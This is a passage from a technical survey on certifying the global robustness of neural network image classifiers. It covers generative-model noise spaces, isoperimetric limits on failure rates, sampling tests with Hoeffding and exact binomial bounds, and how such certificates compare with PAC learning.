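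Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, criticised the proposal because the noise values have no meaning for a person and the tests cover only finitely many images. Their own system uses two meaningful numbers, a vehicle's distance from a lane marker and its heading angle. One network turns these into a 16 × 16 black-and-white image, and a second network uses the image to estimate the distance.

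The range of distances and angles was divided into a grid of 400 cells. For each cell, a solver tries to prove that the estimated distance is always within 0.25 metres of the true distance. It returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". A counterexample is a specific distance and angle, so an engineer can understand it without looking at the image. A proof covers infinitely many images, but only those that the generative model produces.

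The second criticism applies to Fijalkow and Gupta's experiments but not to their definition of global robustness, which already covers every point in each ball. The first criticism is fair, but the problem is hard to avoid entirely. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added gaps of varying width to the lane marker and, because distance and angle don't describe these gaps, also had to add learned noise to their generator.

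Others have since certified regions of noise space in networks for more complicated images. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) does this along line segments, either proving that no point on a segment fails or bounding the probability that a random point does. The paper also notes that a trusted generator can be used to test a classifier, or a trusted classifier to test a generator. Global correctness relies on the first kind of test.

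*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) covers a whole ball around the noise vector that encodes a given input. It uses interval bound propagation, an incomplete method that computes lower and upper limits for every neuron, layer by layer. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also defines verification over sets of noise vectors, and aims to cover changes in real-world conditions that a ball around the pixel values doesn't describe. Getting a failure rate from any of these methods would require running it at many random noise vectors.

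Among these authors, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) came closest to measuring Fijalkow and Gupta's quantity, in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*. They trained a separate generator for each MNIST digit, with 64 noise values as input. One of their measures is the share of generated images for which no error lies within a given distance in noise space. This is one minus the failure rate, averaged over the classes, apart from an optional step that first shrinks the noise vector. They estimated it by attacking the classifier with projected gradient descent on the noise, which can miss errors, so the estimate may make a classifier look more robust than it is.

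Across MNIST and two sets of photographs, robustness in noise space was associated with ordinary accuracy but not with robustness to pixel changes. On MNIST, training on noisy images nearly doubled the average L2 distance to the closest error in image space, while accuracy stayed at about 99%. There is a mathematical reason to expect a link between accuracy and robustness in noise space.

### The limit that accuracy sets

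A classifier that makes errors on generated images can't be very robust in noise space, whatever its design. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives limits on this robustness from a classical result about Gaussian distributions.

Let A be the set of noise vectors that lead to a wrong answer, and let q be its probability. A noise vector fails at noise radius s if it lies within distance s of A. The failure rate is therefore the probability of A expanded by s in every direction.

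How much probability the growth adds depends on the shape of A. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, proved in the 1970s, says that among all sets of probability q the one that grows least is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. For a half-space the calculation is easy. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian value is at most t. A half-space of probability q begins at distance −Φ⁻¹(q) from the origin (for q below one half). Growing by s brings the boundary closer by s, and the probability becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + s). Every other shape does at least as badly, so

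failure rate at noise radius s ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + s).

The toy example with the leaning stroke is the best case because its errors are exactly the values beyond a threshold. With q = 0.0111, Φ⁻¹(q) is −2.287, and the formula gives the same 3.7% at s = 0.5 and 9.9% at s = 1. A classifier with the same error rate but a more complicated set of errors has a higher failure rate.

The table shows the lowest possible failure rate for several error rates, assuming standard Gaussian noise and L2 distance. The last two rows correspond to the best and worst MNIST networks on the augmented generator.

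| Error rate q | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 14% |
| 1.11% | 3.7% | 9.9% | 39% |
| 2.3% | 6.7% | 16% | 50% |
| 7.2% | 17% | 32% | 71% |

The accuracy of those networks therefore rules out a tolerance below 16% at a noise radius of 1, although nobody measured their global robustness. A classifier with a failure rate of 1% at that radius must misclassify fewer than about 1 in 2,000 generated images. That may be impossible to demonstrate if the generator sometimes produces the wrong digit.

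A noise radius of 1 is also small compared with the distances between noise vectors. A vector of 100 standard Gaussian values typically has a length of about 10, and two such vectors are typically about 14 apart. Yet with an error rate of 1.11%, at least half of all noise vectors lie within 2.29 of an error.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) describe the same effect for noise added directly to an image in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose a linear classifier is wrong on 1% of the noisy versions of a CIFAR-10 photograph, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per value. The noisy images are typically 5.54 away from the original, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away. They also estimated error rates and distances for five neural networks and found that most were close to the best the inequality allows.

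If the noise radius is an L-infinity radius, the limit still holds, because the L-infinity ball contains the L2 ball of the same radius. But the true failure rate can be far higher, depending on the direction in which the errors lie. Changing each of p noise values by s moves the noise vector a distance of s√p, which is 5 when p = 100 and s = 0.5. If the errors form a half-space in that diagonal direction and q = 0.0111, the failure rate is Φ(−2.287 + 5), or 99.7%. If the half-space instead depends on a single noise value, the failure rate is 3.7%.

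### Errors in one class and errors in all

With one generator per class, the inequality applies to each class separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) worked out this case in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*. The average failure rate depends on how the errors are distributed among the classes, and it can be lowest when they are all in one class.

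For example, with ten equally common digits and an overall error rate of 2.3%, the average failure rate at s = 1 is at least 16% if the errors are spread evenly. If they all come from one digit, that digit has an error rate of 23% and a failure rate of at least 60%. The other nine digits may have no failures, so the average can be as low as 6%. Concentrating the errors in one digit doesn't make Fijalkow and Gupta's definition easier to satisfy, because it requires every class to meet the tolerance. The worst class has at least the average error rate, so the limits in the table apply to it.

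The inequality gives no information about a classifier with no errors. If the generators and the classifier are perfect, A is empty, so there is no set to expand. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) makes the same point about a group of earlier results, which derive the existence of adversarial examples from the fact that real classifiers sometimes get ordinary inputs wrong.

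Fawzi and colleagues derive a limit even in that case, because they use a single generator for all classes and count an image as vulnerable if a small change in the noise alters the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. Any classifier that predicts more than one class then has boundaries in noise space, and by the isoperimetric inequality many noise vectors must be close to one. For ten equally common classes, a change in the noise of size at most 0.5 can alter the prediction for at least 63% of images, and a change of size at most 1 can do so for at least 89%. These bounds quantify the collapse that separate generators avoid.

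### How close real classifiers come

Fawzi and colleagues compared their limits with real networks on two data sets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each data set, they trained a generator that takes 100 noise values as input. They estimated the distance within which a quarter of the generated images change class, as a fraction of the typical length of a noise vector or an image. In the image-space columns, the altered image must also come from the generator.

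| Task and network | Error rate | Noise space: limit | Noise space: measured | Image space: limit | Image space: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 11% | 0.016 | 0.0061 | 0.36 | 0.033 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.016 | 0.0061 | 0.36 | 0.031 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.016 | 0.0066 | 0.36 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5.5% | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 0.0048 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.10 | 0.0059 |
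| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.016 | 0.0036 | 0.10 | 0.0083 |

In noise space, the SVHN networks reach about 40% of the limit, and the CIFAR-10 networks between 16% and 23%. The measured distances come from an attack, so the true ones may be smaller. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because reaching the limit exactly would require each class to be a half-space, and ten half-spaces cannot partition a space.

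The shape of the boundaries can greatly affect robustness. With two equally common classes and one flat boundary, 4% of noise vectors lie within 0.05 of the other class. Fawzi and colleagues contrast this with a classifier that divides noise space like a checkerboard, with cells of side 1. If each noise vector has 100 values, at least 99.4% of noise vectors lie within 0.05 of the other class. They conclude that a robust classifier should have boundaries that are as flat as possible in noise space, even if they are complicated in image space.

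Adversarial training on pixels does little to improve robustness in noise space. On CIFAR-10 it made the Wide ResNet about ten times as robust to unrestricted changes in the image, but only a fifth more robust in noise space. This fits what Buzhinsky and colleagues found on their own data sets.

Converting the noise-space limit into one for image space requires a bound on how fast the generator's output can change. If moving z by one unit moves the image by at most L, then two noise vectors within r/L of each other give images within r of each other, and the limit holds with s = r/L. A larger L makes the limit weaker. For MNIST, Zhang and colleagues estimated L at about 8 to 10 for the generators of the digits 0 to 4, compared with 27 for a single generator of all ten digits.

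They then trained classifiers on generated digits and attacked them with L2 changes of up to 3. The best classifier labeled 58.9% of the attacked images correctly, while the upper limit for a classifier with an error rate of 1.5% was 97.2%. The estimates of L come from sampling and are probably too low, so the true limit may be even higher. On these digits, the error rate explains very little of the classifiers' weakness to pixel changes.

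## Testing the claim by sampling

Nobody can compute the failure rate of a real classifier exactly, because that would mean checking every noise vector. The test that Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed estimates it from a random sample. For one class, with an unknown failure rate p, it works like this:

1. Fix the noise radius s, the tolerance α, the error probability β and the number of samples n.
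2. Draw n independent noise vectors.
3. For each one, ask a local robustness oracle whether every noise vector within distance s leads to the right answer. Count the failures, k.
4. Use k and n to compute an upper bound on p. Certify the class if the bound is at most α.

Each draw fails with probability p, independently of the others, so the number of failures, k, has a binomial distribution. That distribution doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network, so a larger image or network makes each check slower but doesn't change how many checks the test needs.

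A sample can by chance contain so few failures that the bound falls below the true failure rate. If β is 5% and we repeated the whole procedure many times, this would happen in at most 5% of the repetitions, which is what 95% statistical confidence means. The probability that this particular classifier meets the tolerance also depends on how plausible that was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

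### Hoeffding's bound

The natural estimate of p is the observed share of failures, p̂ = k/n. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it can be off. Let Xᵢ be 1 if draw i fails and 0 otherwise. For any λ > 0, the estimate is too low by t or more exactly when exp(λ·Σ(p − Xᵢ)) is at least exp(λnt). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches a level c with probability at most m/c. Because the draws are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, which gives

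P(p − p̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt) · E[exp(λ(p − X₁))]ⁿ.

Hoeffding proved that the expectation is at most exp(λ²/8) for any variable that has mean zero and stays within an interval of length 1. The right-hand side is then at most exp(−λnt + nλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4t, so

P(p − p̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

The same limit applies to estimates that are too high, so the probability of an error of t or more in either direction is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to β gives

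n = ln(2/β) / (2t²).

A precision of 0.01 at 95% confidence therefore takes 18,445 samples, and 10,000 samples give a precision of 0.0136. Making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many samples. Li and colleagues use the same inequality when they estimate the failure rate on characters from their probabilistic program.

Fijalkow and Gupta say that 10,000 samples give a precision of 0.01. They use the central limit theorem, under which p̂ is approximately normal. The standard error of p̂ is at most 0.5/√n, which is 0.005 for 10,000 samples, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of the mean, so their figure is right as an approximation. Hoeffding's figure is larger because it holds exactly, for every p and n.

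A certificate is wrong only if the estimate is too low, so we can drop the factor of 2 inside the logarithm. The upper bound on p becomes p̂ + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). With 10,000 samples, the added margin is 0.0122, so this bound can't certify a tolerance of 1% even if no check fails. The margin is this large because Hoeffding's inequality also has to cover failure rates near one half, where the number of failures varies much more than it does near zero.

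### Exact bounds

Suppose no check fails. If p were above α, the probability of this would be below (1 − α)ⁿ. The test therefore needs (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ β, or

n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − α).

With an error probability of 5%, 299 samples are enough for a tolerance of 1%, and 2,995 are enough for a tolerance of 0.1%. At this 95% confidence level, the number of samples needed is about 3/α, where α is the tolerance.

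If k checks fail, the exact binomial bound is the value p_U at which k or fewer failures have probability β:

Σ C(n, j) · p_Uʲ · (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = β, summed over j from 0 to k.

If the true failure rate were above p_U, a count this low would occur with probability less than β. For k = 0, the formula reduces to the zero-failure bound. The table compares the exact bound with Hoeffding's at 95% confidence.

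| Checks | Failures | Observed rate | Hoeffding upper bound | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| 299 | 1 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| 299 | 3 | 1.0% | 8.1% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.63% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

A test with 299 samples takes little computation, but it often rejects classifiers that meet the tolerance. A classifier with a failure rate of 0.5% passes all 299 checks only 22% of the time, and one with a failure rate of 0.1% does so 74% of the time. Larger samples allow some failures. A designer can certify a tolerance of 1% with one failure in 473 checks, two in 628, or up to 83 in 10,000. With 10,000 checks, a classifier with a failure rate of 0.5% passes almost every time.

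Bounding each of the ten digits separately takes ten tests. If each test has a 5% probability of error, the probability that at least one bound is wrong can be much higher. Reducing the error probability to 0.5% per digit keeps the total at 5% or less, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If there are no failures, 528 samples per digit are then enough, or 5,280 in total.

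This lets the designer publish a separate bound for every class. Fijalkow and Gupta's definition requires only that all ten classes meet the tolerance, and 299 samples per class are enough to test that. If the digit 7 misses the tolerance, for example, a certificate for all ten classes would be false. The designer would issue it only if the sampled 7s passed their test, which happens at most 5% of the time, regardless of the other digits' results.

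### What the test costs

If each check takes a minute, 299 checks take five hours, 5,280 take under four days, and 10,000 take a week. The 18,445 checks for a precision of 0.01 take almost 13 days. Fijalkow and Gupta reported that one check on a medium-sized network took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes. They assumed that a decent estimate needed tens of thousands of checks, and they thought that many was feasible for one classifier but not for comparing training methods.

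The zero-failure bound reduces the number of checks, but each check may take longer than a minute because the verifier has to handle the generator as well as the classifier. The generator alone has four hidden layers with 2,576 neurons in total.

The checks are independent, so they can run on many machines at once. Verifying similar inputs together can also save time. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen do this for groups of balls, although merging balls can leave more neurons undecided.

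Sampling usually finds a failure quickly when a classifier is fragile. Judging by their accuracy on images from the augmented generator, the MNIST networks in Fijalkow and Gupta's experiments must have failure rates of at least 16% at a noise radius of 1. At a rate of 16%, the first failure comes after about six checks on average.

### Errors in the oracle

If the tester counts a verifier's "unknown" as a pass, the bound no longer holds. For one CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of test images and ran out of time on 6.58%. Counting those 6.58% as robust would lower the observed failure rate from 34.0% to 27.4%. Replacing undecided inputs with new draws doesn't fix the problem, because the bound then covers only inputs that the verifier can decide.

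The remedy is to count every undecided input as a failure. Some of these inputs are robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls them false negatives, and they can only make the bound too high. The tester may also give the verifier more time on the undecided inputs, even after seeing the results, because a sound verifier never proves a non-robust input robust, however long it runs.

False proofs are more serious. If the verifier wrongly approves a share e of all inputs, the true failure rate can be as high as α + e, and a larger sample doesn't reduce e. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a benchmark by Manino and colleagues on which 3% of verification tools' verdicts were wrong. The benchmark targets rounding errors, so the usual rate is probably lower. But if a verifier did wrongly approve 3% of inputs, the true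 failure rate under a 1% certificate could be as high as 4%.

One remedy is to prove the checking program correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier programs for certifying globally robust networks can be exploited in some circumstances. Some relied on power iteration, which approximates how much a layer can stretch a vector and may underestimate it. Tobler and colleagues wrote and verified a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs.

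Rounding also affects counterexamples. Under the VNN-COMP 2026 rules, described by Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample that violates the property only within an output tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but doesn't count as evidence against a tool that claims to have proved the property. For the sampling test, counting such a case as a failure is safest. The competition discourages guessing, since a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

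If the tester uses an attack as the oracle and it fails on all 299 inputs, the tester can conclude only that this attack, with these settings, succeeds on at most 1% of inputs. The classifier might still have a counterexample in every ball, so a tester who can't run a verifier should name the attack in the claim. Even with a verifier available, the tester should run the attack first, because any counterexample it finds shows that the classifier isn't robust at that input without running the verifier.

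### Adapting the claim to the sample

The test's error probability also holds only if the designer doesn't adjust the claim after seeing the results. Suppose the oracle returns the largest safe radius for each of 299 inputs, and the designer reports either the largest radius at which no input fails (with a bound of 1.0%) or the largest at which only one fails (with a bound of 1.6%), whichever looks better. Having just these two options can raise the probability of a false claim from 5% to 7.6%.

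The simplest remedy is to fix the radius in advance, or to choose it using one sample and test it on another. Another remedy is to use a bound that holds for all radii at once.

Another option is to fix the tolerance and compute the radius from the sample by a rule chosen in advance, such as taking the smallest of the 299 safe radii. This radius is too large only if the sample contains none of the least robust 1% of inputs, which has a probability of less than 5%. *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) uses a more general version of this idea, called the scenario approach. It computes a safety level for a network's outputs from the sample, using enough inputs for the result to hold with high probability.

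Repeating a failed test also makes an undeserved certificate more likely. If the true failure rate is just above 1%, a designer who is allowed a second attempt with 299 new inputs has nearly a 10% chance overall of getting one. Planning for two attempts from the start, with an error probability of 2.5% each, keeps the total below 5% but takes 368 inputs per attempt.

The draws must also be independent of the classifier. Training can make a network robust only around its training images, so testing it on those images provides little evidence about new ones. With a generator, the designer can easily produce new images by sampling new noise vectors. The designer also needs new vectors after retraining the network on counterexamples from an earlier test.

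Choosing the best of several networks after testing them also makes the result too optimistic. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, and verified each on the same 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per check. At an L-infinity radius of 0.007, the share of images certified as robust averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points, although the networks were almost equally accurate. Networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of 0.99.

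On photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. Chance may explain much of this, because a share estimated from 50 images has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, and the standard deviation between networks was only 5 to 12 points. Le and Cao call it unsound to pick the best seed after verification, and they recommend reporting confidence intervals. Drawing a fresh sample for the chosen network solves the statistical part of the problem, as does testing all ten networks on 528 inputs each.

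### Averaging over each ball

Some methods draw random points inside each ball instead of using a verifier. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) defines "tower robustness" as the probability that the classifier correctly labels a random point in the ball around a random image. This equals the share of the ball that the classifier labels correctly, averaged over images.

If the classifier is right on 99.9% of a ball, the ball adds 0.999 to this average, but it counts as a failure in the basic test. If every ball had errors in a ten-millionth of its volume, tower robustness would be 0.9999999 and the failure rate 100%. The share of images on which the classifier is right throughout the ball is therefore a lower bound on tower robustness, but not the other way round. (Special sampling methods can estimate very rare errors inside a ball, at a higher cost.)

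For each image, Mu and Lim test whether the share of errors in the ball is at most κ. They draw m random points and count the errors, j. The image passes if a ball with an error share of κ would produce j or fewer errors with probability at most γ, calculated from the exact binomial distribution. (They write α for γ.) With their default values, κ = γ = 0.1, an image passes if 22 random points are all correct. If a share A of images passes, their lower bound on tower robustness is

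(1 − κ)(A − γ)/(1 + γ).

The factor 1 − κ allows for errors in balls that pass, and the subtraction of γ allows for images that pass by chance. At the default values, the bound can't exceed 0.74 even if every image passes, partly because of a sign error in the derivation. The denominator should be 1 − γ, which would raise the maximum to 0.9, so the published bound is valid but needlessly low.

They applied the method to networks from six training methods, using all 10,000 test images from each of MNIST (L-infinity radius 0.1) and CIFAR-10 (radius 8/255). On CIFAR-10, the highest lower bound was over 90.6%, for a network trained against the worst of many random perturbations. Under their formula, a bound this high requires both κ and γ to be smaller than their defaults. Projected gradient descent training came second, at slightly over 80%. A network trained to be easy to verify had one of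 the lowest bounds, even when they combined proofs with sampling.

These figures treat the share of test images that pass as the share in the whole population. With 10,000 images, a 95% guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality would require lowering A by only 0.012.

Mu and Lim use the exact binomial test because they consider a common approximation, the Agresti–Coull interval, unreliable in small samples. In their example, 2 of 30 points are errors and κ is 0.01. The exact test doesn't pass the image. Used correctly, the approximation doesn't pass it either, because the upper limit for the error share would have to be below κ, and it is about 0.19. Mu and Lim say the approximation would pass the image because its lower limit, 0.0153, is above κ, but a lower limit above κ is evidence of too many errors.

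### Robustness per class with gRoMA

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) describes a tool that also averages over balls but scores each output class separately. The tool draws images of a class, discards those that the network misclassifies, computes a local score for each of the rest, and averages the scores. The basic test would count the discarded images as failures.

The local score comes from an earlier method, *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021). RoMA draws random perturbations of an image and, for each one, records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong class. It then fits a normal distribution to these values and calculates how often they would exceed a threshold. In one example, the values have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, so about 96% of perturbations stay below a threshold of 0.6. The fitted distribution lets RoMA estimate the probability of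 errors too rare to appear in the sample.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the normal distribution fits the tail. The values passed a test of normality for only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For the others, RoMA applies a power transformation and tests again, and if the values still don't pass, it returns "fail". In the experiment that compared classes, it produced a score for 90.48% of images. Levy and Katz say that the normality test guarantees sound scores, but passing such a test doesn't prove that the distribution is normal, especially beyond the sampled values.

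Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz tested gRoMA on a CIFAR-10 network with about 800,000 parameters and 93.7% accuracy. They used 100 images per class and an L-infinity radius of 0.04, and testing each class took less than 21 minutes. Airplanes had the highest score, 99.91%, and cats and ships had the lowest, 99.52%. All the airplane images showed an Airbus A320-200, so that score may not apply to other airplanes.

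They also report that the probability of an error of more than 5 percentage points is below 0.16% for every class. This figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs a range that contains every possible score. They used five standard deviations on either side of the mean, based on the observed scores and an assumption of normality. But if 1% of the images in a class had a score of zero, a sample of 100 would miss them all 37% of the time, and the range estimated from it would be far too narrow. With the full range from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's bound on this probability is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence would then take 738 images per class.

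With 100 images per class, gRoMA's guarantee is too weak to rank classes whose scores differ by less than half a point. The earlier RoMA experiment gives better evidence that classes differ. On another CIFAR-10 network, with about 1,000 test images per class, the average score was 97.1% for cats and 99.4% for trucks. This gap is about seven standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although both averages depend on the fitted normal curves.

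## How the guarantee compares with PAC learning

The sampling test rarely certifies a classifier whose failure rate is above the tolerance. Similarly, a PAC learner guarantees that, with high probability, its error is small. The test matches PAC learning more closely than Fijalkow and Gupta's definition of global robustness does, because that definition, which they call "reminiscent" of PAC learning, lacks one of PAC learning's two parameters.

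### Valiant's definition

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) asked which concepts a machine can learn from examples without being programmed with them. An unknown rule, the target, answers yes or no for every input. The learner is told only which class of rules the target belongs to. It then receives random examples and must output its own rule, the hypothesis.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give the form that is now standard. Let H be a class of rules, chosen before anyone sees the data. H is PAC learnable if there are an algorithm and a sample size n(α, β) such that, for every target c in H, every distribution D over inputs, and every α and β between 0 and 1,

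P[err(h) ≤ α] ≥ 1 − β.

Here h is the algorithm's output after it receives at least n(α, β) examples drawn independently from D and labeled by c. The error err(h) is the probability that h disagrees with c on a new input drawn from D.

The definition contains two probabilities. The error err(h) is a probability over the next input, and keeping it below α makes the hypothesis "approximately correct". The outer probability is taken over the sample and accounts for "probably". A learner needs both allowances because even a typical sample leaves out some rare inputs, and an unlucky one may contain only copies of a single input.

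Valiant also required the algorithm to run in time polynomial in 1/α, 1/β, the size of the target and the number of input variables. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David leave running time out of their basic definition. They note that any learnable class can be learned from a number of examples polynomial in 1/α and log(1/β). Finding a good hypothesis in polynomial time can still be impossible.

Valiant's original paper also differs from the textbook in using a single number h for both limits, so that α = β = 1/h, although he remarked that two separate numbers would be more precise. Another difference is that his learner receives only positive examples, and its hypothesis may err only by outputting no when the target outputs yes.

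The simplest rules he showed to be learnable are conjunctions, such as "A and not C". To learn this one from examples with three yes-or-no properties, the learner starts with the conjunction of all six possible conditions (A, not A, B, not B, C, not C). Each positive example removes the conditions it violates. An example with A and B but without C leaves "A and B and not C". If the next positive example has only A, it removes B, which leaves the target rule. The learner never removes a condthat belongs to the target, because every positive example satisfies those conditions. Until it has removed all the superfluous conditions, it may reject some positive examples, but it never accepts a negative one.

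### Matching the parameters

Fijalkow and Gupta define (ε, δ)-robustness, and PAC learning also traditionally uses ε and δ. The letters don't correspond.

| Role | Fijalkow and Gupta | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | Valiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance α: the share of inputs that may go wrong | δ | ε | 1/h |
| Error probability β: the chance that the sample misleads | none | δ | 1/h |
| Noise radius s: how far the noise may move | ε | none | none |

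The paper's δ corresponds to PAC learning's accuracy parameter, ε. It limits how often the classifier fails, for whatever reason. The paper describes δ as quantifying the probability that the generative model produces a realistic image, but nothing in the formula measures realism. The description makes some sense as advice on choosing δ. Since human raters recognised 96% of the generated digits, the paper concludes that a classifier should do equally well to match human perception, which means δ = 0.04.

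Fijalkow and Gupta's definition has no counterpart to δ, the error probability in PAC learning. The definition doesn't mention a sample, so for given generators, a classifier either satisfies it or doesn't. (They write "provably approximately correct" instead of "probably approximately correct", which omits the word that refers to δ.) An error probability is needed only when someone uses sampling to test whether a classifier satisfies the definition. Even then, Fijalkow and Gupta give the precision of their estimate without a confidence level.

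The ε in the robustness guarantee is a distance, but the basic PAC definition doesn't use distances between inputs. The more general version in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book can include the noise radius because it replaces the error with the average of any loss function. Let the loss at z be 1 if some noise vector within distance s leads to a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then the failure rate. At s = 0, it is the ordinary PAC error on generated images, which Fijalkow and Gupta bound in their definition of global correctness. Measuring this loss for a given classifier is much easier than learning a classifier that keeps it small.

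### What the definition leaves out

PAC learnability is a property of a class of rules, and establishing it requires an algorithm that succeeds whichever rule in the class is the target. Global robustness, by contrast, describes a single classifier, whether it was trained by gradient descent or written by hand.

A PAC learner must return a good hypothesis with probability at least 1 − β. The sampling test involves no learner, so a positive result isn't guaranteed, and the test may never issue a certificate. The zero-failure test often fails to certify classifiers that meet the tolerance, without violating its guarantee.

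The guarantee doesn't involve a hypothesis class either, which matters because some classes are too hard to learn. Valiant pointed out that a secure encryption scheme is a function that is easy to compute but can't be reconstructed from examples in polynomial time. If such schemes exist, the class of all functions that small circuits can compute isn't learnable in his sense. That doesn't make a given circuit harder to test. As long as a tester can obtain the right answer for each sampled input, 299 checks are as informative about an encryption function as about a conjunction.

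A PAC learner must also work for every distribution, while Fijalkow and Gupta fix one for each class, the output of its generator. The sampling test is more general than their definition in this respect, because the binomial calculation behind it works for any generator. But each certificate applies only to the generator that supplied the sample. PAC learning has the same restriction, since it measures the hypothesis's error on the distribution that produced the examples, so training on one person's handwriting gives no guarantee for another's.

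The guarantee also lacks PAC learning's polynomial time limit. The test needs few samples, but each one requires a local robustness check, and exact checks on ReLU networks are NP-complete. So unless P = NP, a test that uses exact checks can't always run in time polynomial in the size of the network. Replacing the exact check with a fast attack would meet the limit, but the test would then bound only how often that attack succeeds.

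### The price of choosing from a class

The guarantees for testing and learning come from the same calculation. Suppose the hypothesis class H is finite and contains the target, and the learner outputs any hypothesis that makes no error on n examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive the required number of examples as follows.

1. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is above α. A particular bad hypothesis gets one random example right with probability below 1 − α, so it gets all n right with probability below (1 − α)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−αn).
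2. The learner can go wrong only if at least one bad hypothesis gets all n examples right. H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so adding up their probabilities shows that the learner goes wrong with probability at most |H|·exp(−αn).
3. Requiring this to be at most β and solving for n gives

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/β)) / α.

For a single fixed classifier, |H| = 1 and ln|H| = 0, so the bound reduces to ln(1/β)/α. This is the zero-failure bound, made slightly looser by replacing (1 − α)ⁿ with exp(−αn). With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, it gives 300 samples instead of 299. For a class of 2²⁰ hypotheses, about a million, the same α and β give 1,686 samples.

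PAC learning needs the extra samples because the learner uses them to choose a hypothesis. With 1,686 samples, it is at least 95% likely that every bad hypothesis in the class makes an error on the sample, so the learner can safely pick any hypothesis that makes none. With 299 samples, many bad hypotheses can make no errors. A hypothesis with an error of 2% has a 0.24% chance of passing 299 checks, so if all 2²⁰ hypotheses had this error, about 2,500 of them would pass on average.

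Because the bound depends on the logarithm of |H|, doubling the size of the class adds only 69 samples at this tolerance. For each of 20 properties, a conjunction can include the property, its negation or neither, which makes 3²⁰ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. For this class, the bound requires 2,497 examples, compared with about a million possible inputs.

For neural networks, even the logarithm is large. A network with 40,000 parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, has up to 2 to the power 1,280,000 different settings. The formula then requires about 89 million examples, while MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the finite-class bound gives no useful guarantee for such a network from its training data. Once the parameters are fixed after training, 300 new samples without a failure are enough to certify the network to the same tolerance.

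### Tuning on the sample

The calculation for |H| = 1 assumes that the classifier was fixed before the sample was drawn. A designer who adjusts the classifier to the test sample needs the larger sample required for |H| > 1, because the certificate can be false if any bad classifier the designer might have chosen passes the test.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate the extreme case with a classifier that memorises the sample. It gives the right label for every example in the sample and 0 for every other input. In their setting, half the inputs have the label 1 and exact repeats practically never occur, so its error is zero on the sample and 50% on new inputs. Applying the single-classifier bound to 299 memorised examples would certify an error of at most 1%.

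Milder tuning needs fewer samples. Suppose a designer makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to add a layer or keep a penalty term, and bases each on the same sample. If training is otherwise deterministic, this process can produce at most 2²⁰ classifiers, all of which the designer could have listed in advance, so the bound of 1,686 samples covers whichever one results. This argument does not extend to retraining the network on the failed inputs, because the result can then depend on every detail of the sample.

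*Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides, gives an invented example of how choosing the best of many classifiers by test score can mislead. Facebook has a face recognition program that it knows to be 95% accurate. It holds a contest, scores 20,000 entries on the same labelled images, and the winner gets 98% right. If the test used only 100 images and every entry were really 95% accurate, about 118 entries would be expected to get all 100 right, so a score of 98% would be no reason to switch.

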